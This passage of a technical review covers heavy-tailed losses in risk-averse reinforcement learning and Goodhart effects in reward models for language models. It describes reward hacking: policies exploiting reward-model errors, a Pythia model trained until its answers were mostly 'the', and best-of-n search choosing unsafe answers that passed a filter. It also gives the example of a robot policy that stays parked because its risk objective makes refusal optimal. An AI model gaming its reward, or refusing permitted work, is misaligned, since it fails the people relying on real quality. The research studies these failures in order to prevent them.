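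The seller of the option must pay the amount by which a share's price exceeds 140 after 63 trading days. The price starts at 100, so the seller usually pays nothing. But in the simulation, the price jumps about once every ten years, typically by around half, and a jump can make the payment very large. The policy buys and sells the share each day to offset this risk. The hedging error is the loss that remains at the end, and a negative error is a profit.

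Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained two policies to minimise CVaR at the 99.9% level. Both had the same network design and training paths, but one estimated CVaR by averaging the worst losses and the other used the tail fit. They tested both policies on 100,000 ordinary simulated markets and on 3,000 markets from the 0.1% in which the option payment was largest.

| Hedging error | Average of worst losses | Tail fit |
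|---|---|---|
| Ordinary markets, mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Ordinary markets, 95th percentile | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Extreme markets, mean | 17.5 | 10.0 |
| Extreme markets, 95th percentile | 49.2 | 35.5 |
| Extreme markets, largest | 114.3 | 84.4 |

The tail fit reduced the mean error by 43% in extreme markets and left it almost unchanged in ordinary ones. The advantage remained across training sets of 50,000 to 400,000 paths, though adding paths did not steadily improve either policy.

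The result does not show that the tail fit lowered CVaR. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn against reading the extreme-market figures as an equal reduction in overall risk. They selected those markets by the size of the option payment, but a policy's worst losses can occur in other markets, for example when the share price falls after the policy has bought heavily. Over four training runs, the tail fit reduced CVaR faster at first, but the two methods had similar CVaR after about 20 of the 50 passes through the data.

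The jumps were also simulated, with the logarithms of their sizes drawn from a Gaussian. The resulting prices are heavy-tailed but do not follow a power law, and all their moments are finite. Real market prices could have a heavier tail.

The training method could not represent a much heavier tail anyway, because it uses the method of moments, which cannot return a $\xi$ above 1/2. If the true $\xi$ were 0.8 and $s=50$, this limit would make the estimated distance from the threshold to the CVaR less than half the true distance, even with the mean excess known exactly.

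### Successful episodes that training ignores

CVaR training can fail because it learns only from bad episodes. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this "blindness to success". In their maze, a short path to the goal passes a zone where a guard is present 20% of the time and, when present, takes an average of 32 points from the agent. A longer path avoids the guard. The agent loses a point per step, up to 32, and earns 16 for reaching the goal.

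The long path is best for the worst 5% of outcomes, but standard CVaR training did not learn it. At times, the agent took the long path in up to half of its training episodes, but none of these episodes was among the worst 5%, so they had no effect on the policy. In most training steps, none of the worst episodes reached the guard or the goal, and all of them scored exactly −32. Because these scores were identical, the algorithm had no information about which actions were better, and learning stopped.

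Greenberg and colleagues prove that larger batches do not solve this problem. If a share $\beta$ of episodes tie for the worst score and training uses only the worst share $p<\beta$, the chance of escaping within $n$ steps is at most $ne^{-2N(\beta-p)^2}$, where $N$ is the number of episodes per step. With $\beta=0.25$, $p=0.05$ and $N=400$, the chance of escaping within a million steps is below 1 in 10 million, and a larger $N$ lowers this bound further.

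Their remedy starts by training on all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst ones. It also simulates dangerous conditions more often and corrects for this with importance weights. Both changes were necessary in the maze, since gradual narrowing alone taught the agent to take the short path and oversampling alone left it stuck. In a simulated driving task where training targeted the worst 1% of outcomes, the combined method reduced the CVaR cost by 28%, while standard CVaR training did worse than training on average reward. The method works only if the engineer can control at least some of the dangerous conditions.

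Other remedies are also meant to learn from better episodes. *Return Capping* (2025) caps high returns instead of discarding the episodes that earned them, and *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds information from the quantiles. Zeng and Dixit maximise average reward while limiting CVaR, which also keeps successful episodes in the objective.

### When the robot refuses to move

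A policy may also refuse to act because refusing is the best choice under its objective. Suppose a robot earns 10 points per delivery, except for one delivery in 1,000 that loses 500, and earns nothing by staying parked. The average delivery earns 9.5 points. The worst 10% of deliveries earn an average of 4.9 points, but the worst 5% lose an average of 0.2, so a policy trained at the 95% level will leave the robot parked. Better optimisation will not change this. The engineer has to lower the level, penalise missed deliveries, or make the deliveries safer.

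The timing of the CVaR calculation also affects the policy's caution. To minimise CVaR over a whole trip, a robot generally has to account for how much it has already lost, so He and colleagues give their policy a running loss budget as an extra input. The drone policies apply CVaR separately at each step, which does not necessarily minimise CVaR over the whole flight.

### Infinite CVaR and losses missing from the simulator

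If $\xi$ is 1 or more, the mean loss is infinite, and so is CVaR at every level. CVaR then cannot rank two policies, even if one loses twice as much as the other at every quantile. Software may still report a finite number, because any sample has a finite average and the fitting procedure may exclude large values of $\xi$. Davar and colleagues reject fits with $\xi$ above 0.9 to prevent extremely large estimates. An engineer can use a quantile instead, or set a realistic maximum loss, such as the price of the robot plus the largest possible compensation claim. If the engineer sets a maximum, the result may depend mainly on its value and on how often losses reach it.

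Tail fitting can extrapolate to larger losses of the kinds in the simulator, but it cannot account for causes the simulator leaves out. If the simulated robot meets traffic jams but no trains, its moderately bad trips show how long delays can become, but not how likely or severe collisions on a level crossing would be. In a milder case, every version of the drone that Liu and colleagues tested got stuck in a corner of a U-shaped obstacle, probably because such shapes were rare in training. They suggest adding similar situations to the simulator.

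## Optimising a learned reward with heavy-tailed errors

A satellite receiver's error does not depend on the delivery robot's goals. When the error is in the reward, however, optimisation favours the actions whose rewards are most overestimated. Repeated trials average out random noise in observed rewards, but not the error in a learned reward function, which gives the same wrong score every time. Most research on this problem concerns language models, because their training relies heavily on learned rewards.

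### Reward models and the Kullback–Leibler penalty

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer from a language model, so developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a separate network, the reward model, to score the preferred answers higher. They then train the language model to give answers that score well. The score is a proxy reward, meaning that it stands in for the quality people want. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) attributes errors in the proxy reward to noisy human judgements and randomness in training.

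A reward model is most reliable on answers like those in its training data, so developers penalise the language model for moving away from its starting point. If $U(y)$ is the proxy reward of answer $y$, $\pi_0$ the starting model and $\pi$ the trained one, training maximises

$$E_\pi[U]-\beta D(\pi\|\pi_0),\qquad D(\pi\|\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in nats, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a model stops giving answers that held half of the original probability and doubles the probability of the rest, the divergence is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats. If the objective has a maximum, the best policy gives each answer $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)e^{U(y)/\beta}$.

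### A high score at almost no divergence

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ the error. It proves that if $U$ is heavy-tailed with a finite mean under the starting model, then for any chosen level, some policy has an average proxy reward above that level and a divergence from the starting model as close to zero as desired.

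The proof constructs the policy by raising the total probability of all answers scoring above a high threshold $t$ to $c/t$, keeping their relative probabilities the same. Each scores more than $t$, so together they add at least about $c$ to the mean. The divergence is at most about $(c/t)\ln(1/P(U>t))$. For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence falls to zero as $t$ rises.

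Suppose $P(U>t)=1/t^2$ for $t\ge1$, so the mean is 2. One answer in 100 million scores above 10,000, and these answers score 20,000 on average. A policy that gives such answers once in 1,000 times raises the mean by about 20. Its divergence is

$$0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-8}}+0.999\ln 0.999\approx 0.01\text{ nats}.$$

Monteiro Paes and colleagues give $\sqrt{2\sigma^2D}$ as the largest possible rise for a Gaussian reward with variance $\sigma^2$. With unit variance and the same divergence, this limit is only 0.14. The table shows the same calculation for higher thresholds.

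| Threshold | Share of answers above it after training | Divergence, nats | Rise in mean, power law | Largest rise, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.14 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 20 | 0.017 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.000002 | 20 | 0.002 |

The objective has no maximum however large $\beta$ is, because a policy can always move further into the tail and collect more reward for less penalty.

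The true value hardly changes, because a small divergence permits only a small change in the mean of a light-tailed quantity, as Kwa and colleagues also prove. If $V$ is Gaussian with unit variance, the first policy in the table can change the average of $V$ by at most 0.14, however bad the high-scoring answers are. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the true value stays near its starting level. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The catastrophe in this theorem is that training fails to improve the true value. The average true value could fall a long way only if $V$ had a heavy tail of very bad outcomes.

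### When a weaker penalty helps

If $V$ and $X$ are instead independent and light-tailed, the factor $e^{U/\beta}$ splits into $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$, so training reweights the true value exactly as it would without any error. Kwa and colleagues prove that if $V$ has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as $\beta$ falls to zero. Strictly, this needs tails lighter than every exponential, as a Gaussian's are, because otherwise the average of $e^{U/\beta}$ becomes infinite once $\beta$ is small enough.

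If $V$ and $X$ are independent Gaussians with unit variance, setting $\beta=0.5$ raises the mean of each by 2. The proxy reward therefore rises by 4, and half of that is real improvement. Halving $\beta$ doubles both the proxy's rise and the real improvement.

Under slightly stronger conditions, Kwa and colleagues find the same contrast when optimisation means accepting only answers that score above a threshold. When the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, a very high total almost always comes from one large error, as in the single-big-jump rule. The average true value of the accepted answers then returns to that of ordinary answers.

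They checked this with simulations that picked the candidate with the highest proxy reward from up to 65,536 candidates, with true values twice as spread out as the errors. Under Gaussian error, the true value of the chosen candidate rose steadily with the number of candidates. Under lognormal or Student-t error, it rose at first and then declined, usually after 100 to 1,000 candidates. Under an error with an infinite mean, picking the candidate with the highest proxy reward hardly improved the true value.

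### When the error depends on the true value

Independence is doubtful in practice. A reward model that overrates confident answers makes its largest errors on answers that are confident and wrong. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this, and show that an unbiased, light-tailed error is not enough without independence. In their counterexample, $V$ is a standard Gaussian, and the error has a variance of 4 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Very high scores then come from mediocre answers with large errors. (They give the limiting true value as 0, but direct calculation gives 1. Either way, it stops growing.)

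In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising strongly against small reward models lowered true quality, which should not happen if the errors are independent and light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were probably not independent, though they cannot rule out heavy tails.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, show that dependence between the true value and the error can turn one form into the other. In their example, the true value is exponentially distributed, and the error follows a power law and tends to be largest when the true value is small. As the proxy reward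 $m$ rises, the average true value falls towards zero, its minimum, in proportion to $m^{-a}$, where $a$ is the error's tail index, so it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail.

For jointly Gaussian $V$ and $X$ with variances $v$ and $w$ and covariance $c$, they find that the average true value at high proxy rewards is about

$$\frac{v+c}{v+w+2c}\,m.$$

The expected true value rises with the proxy reward $m$ whenever the true value has a larger variance than the error, but it can fall if the error has the larger variance. For example, if the true value has variance $v=1$, the error has variance $w=4$ and their covariance is $c=-1.5$, each extra point of proxy reward lowers the expected true value by a quarter of a point, even without heavy tails.

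### Two reward models measured in 2024

Kwa and colleagues measured the score distributions of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) looked approximately Gaussian. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts by a Llama 2 chat model also looked approximately Gaussian, apart from a longer tail on the low side. Its scores for random tokens had a heavier tail than a Gaussian and one outlier, but the Hill estimator gave no clear sign of a power law. The Llama result is more relevant because real training starts from a model that writes sensible text.

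They also searched directly for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best one scored only about 2.6 points above average, and the Llama model would produce it with a probability of about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points.

These 2024 measurements suggest that the two models had light-tailed errors, but they don't rule out a heavy tail further out. In the worked example, the damage came from answers with a probability of 1 in 100 million, and a sample of 16,000 would almost certainly contain none. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues also warn that future reward sources could have heavier tails, since many real quantities are heavy-tailed.

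The theorem shows only that the bad policies exist, so training may never find them, even with a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely grow together, which might let the true value rise. Monteiro Paes and colleagues provide some indirect support. They found that, on a summarisation task and a safety task, three common training methods fell well short of the highest reward possible at each divergence.

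Training can find such a policy if the error is easy to exploit. Kwa and colleagues trained a Pythia 1B model on a reward with an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The software adjusted the penalty to keep the divergence near a target. Midway through training, the model's answers were reasonable but contained "the" unusually often. By the end, they consisted mostly of that word, and the proxy reward exceeded a billion.

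### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers can also use a reward model without training the language model further. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the software returns the one with the highest score. This makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely as it was before, so returning one of the 1-in-100-million answers once every 1,000 questions would take about 100,000 samples per question.

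Smaller errors can still do harm. Suppose an answer's true value equals its proxy percentile, from 0 to 1, except that answers in the top 5% are worth nothing. If we sample $n$ answers and pick the one with the highest proxy score, its average true value is $\frac{n}{n+1}\,0.95^{\,n+1}$. This rises from 0.45 with one answer to 0.62 with four, then falls to 0.52 with ten and 0.07 with fifty.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the average true value has at most one turning point as $n$ grows. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses this result and a set of answers with both proxy and true scores to find the best $n$. It can also tune a softer rule that picks each of the $n$ answers with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the answer's proxy score. The choice is uniformly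 random at $\lambda=0$ and approaches ordinary best-of-$n$ as $\lambda$ grows.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single question and made the proxy misleading only for the top 5% of scores. With about 50 or more samples, the softer rule with the best $\lambda$ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-$n$. They also trained small reward models on preferences generated by a larger one, which they treated as the true reward. When too much selection lowered the true reward, tuning found the amount that maximised it. When a proxy was consistently wrong, the best setting was no selection.

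HedgeTune needs a one-time calibration against true scores, which come from people or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use. If bad high-scoring answers are too rare to appear in the calibration set, HedgeTune will recommend too much search.

### Caution adapted to each question

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the selection rule separately for each question. Its rewards are bounded between 0 and 1, so none of them is heavy-tailed by the usual definition. The paper instead calls a tail heavy when many answers score near the maximum. It models the gap between a score and the maximum by $P(\text{gap}\le g)=g^{1/\kappa}$, where a larger $\kappa$ means a heavier tail. With $\kappa=2$, 10% of answers lie within 0.01 of the maximum, compared with 1 in 10,000 when $\kappa=0.5$.

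When many answers already score close to 1, stricter selection can raise the proxy reward only a little but still favours overrated answers. Hsu and colleagues therefore argue for cautious selection when $\kappa$ is large and aggressive selection when high scores are rare. Their method estimates $\kappa$ by applying the Hill estimator to the gaps, then chooses a weighting between an exponential and a linear rule. At a typical aggressive setting, the exponential rule might make an answer scoring 0.9 about 55 times as likely as one scoring 0.5, compared with only 1.7 times under the linear rule.

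The experiments tested the method on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with three language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 answers per question. With many samples, best-of-$n$ and its exponential version often lost accuracy even as the proxy reward rose. The linear rule avoided this loss but soon stopped improving. Best-of-Tails generally reached higher accuracy than the linear rule without declining later, and a test on human preferences gave similar results.

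The estimate of $\kappa$ is noisy with fewer than about 50 answers, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge. $\kappa$ also describes the proxy scores, not their errors. Two reward models could give the same $\kappa$ even if one ranked its best answers correctly and the other did not.

### Search behind an imperfect safety filter

Many systems discard answers that a safety model flags as unsafe, then return the remaining answer with the highest reward. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show that whether the returned answer is safe depends on how the reward tails of safe and unsafe answers compare. If 1% of answers are unsafe but still pass the filter and outscore every safe answer, the system returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time with 100 samples and at least 99% of the time with 500.

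In the simulation, 39% of answers were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. Reward errors were Gaussian in both groups that passed, but five times as wide for the unsafe answers. The share of unsafe selections rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192. The wider Gaussian errors among unsafe answers were enough to cause this rise, even though neither group had a heavy tail in the strict sense.

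Wachi and colleagues then sampled 256 answers to each of 714 adversarial prompts and used a separate classifier to judge safety. With the Beaver reward model, the unsafe share rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. With Skywork, it fell to 6.8%. Both tests used the same answers and classifier, so the difference came entirely from how the reward models ranked the answers.

More caution would have helped with Beaver, but not with Skywork. With Skywork, a cautious rule that stayed close to the distribution of accepted answers returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain best-of-$n$. The rule limits how much selection can multiply the filter's mistakes, but it provides no way to identify the answers that were wrongly accepted.

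### Bounded rewards, other penalties and ensembles

Bounding the reward removes the heavy tail. If scores lie between 0 and 10, a divergence of 0.01 nats can raise their average by at most 0.7, however rare the highest-scoring answers are. The drawback is the same as in the level-crossing example, where clipping hid the accidents. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent with clipped profits, which has no incentive to take account of huge gains or losses. A bound is safer when extreme scores are known to be meaningless.

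Bounding the reward does little to improve best-of-$n$. The method uses only the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation leaves its choices unchanged. The rewards in the Best-of-Tails experiments were already bounded, and strong selection still lowered accuracy.

A different penalty can keep large rewards in the objective. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha>1$,

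$$D_\alpha(\pi\|\pi_0)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_y \pi(y)^\alpha\pi_0(y)^{1-\alpha},$$

which penalises large increases in an answer's probability much more heavily. At order 2, the first policy in the table has a divergence of 4.6 nats instead of 0.01. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on this divergence also limits the proxy reward when the tail falls like $e^{-t^\theta}$, which is heavy for $\theta<1$. Their theorem does not cover power laws. For those, Hölder's inequality gives a limit if the order exceeds $a/(a-1)$, which is 2 in this example.

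They note that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they created heavy tails by raising scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. With the Kullback–Leibler penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed during training. With the Rényi penalty, it usually rose and levelled off. But all runs used the same $\beta$, and the Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises. The more stable runs therefore also had a stronger penalty, which may explain part of the improvement.

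Another remedy is to average several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the rewards are bounded and the models' errors average out to zero, the gap between the true reward after training and the ideal shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ models. Averaging does not remove errors that all the models share, and models built from the same base network are likely to share some.

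Averaging does not remove a power-law tail, since one enormous score can dominate the mean. Taking the median helps more, but only partly. If five reward models have independent errors with the $1/t^2$ tail, their median exceeds 10,000 with a probability of about $10^{-23}$, compared with $10^{-8}$ for a single model. A policy that produced such answers once in 1,000 times would still have a divergence of only 0.045 nats, because the divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability. The median helps mainly because training or sampling is extremely unlikely to come across such an answer by chance, so it gives less protection against an optimiser that searches for high scores directly, as Kwa and colleagues did with Starling.
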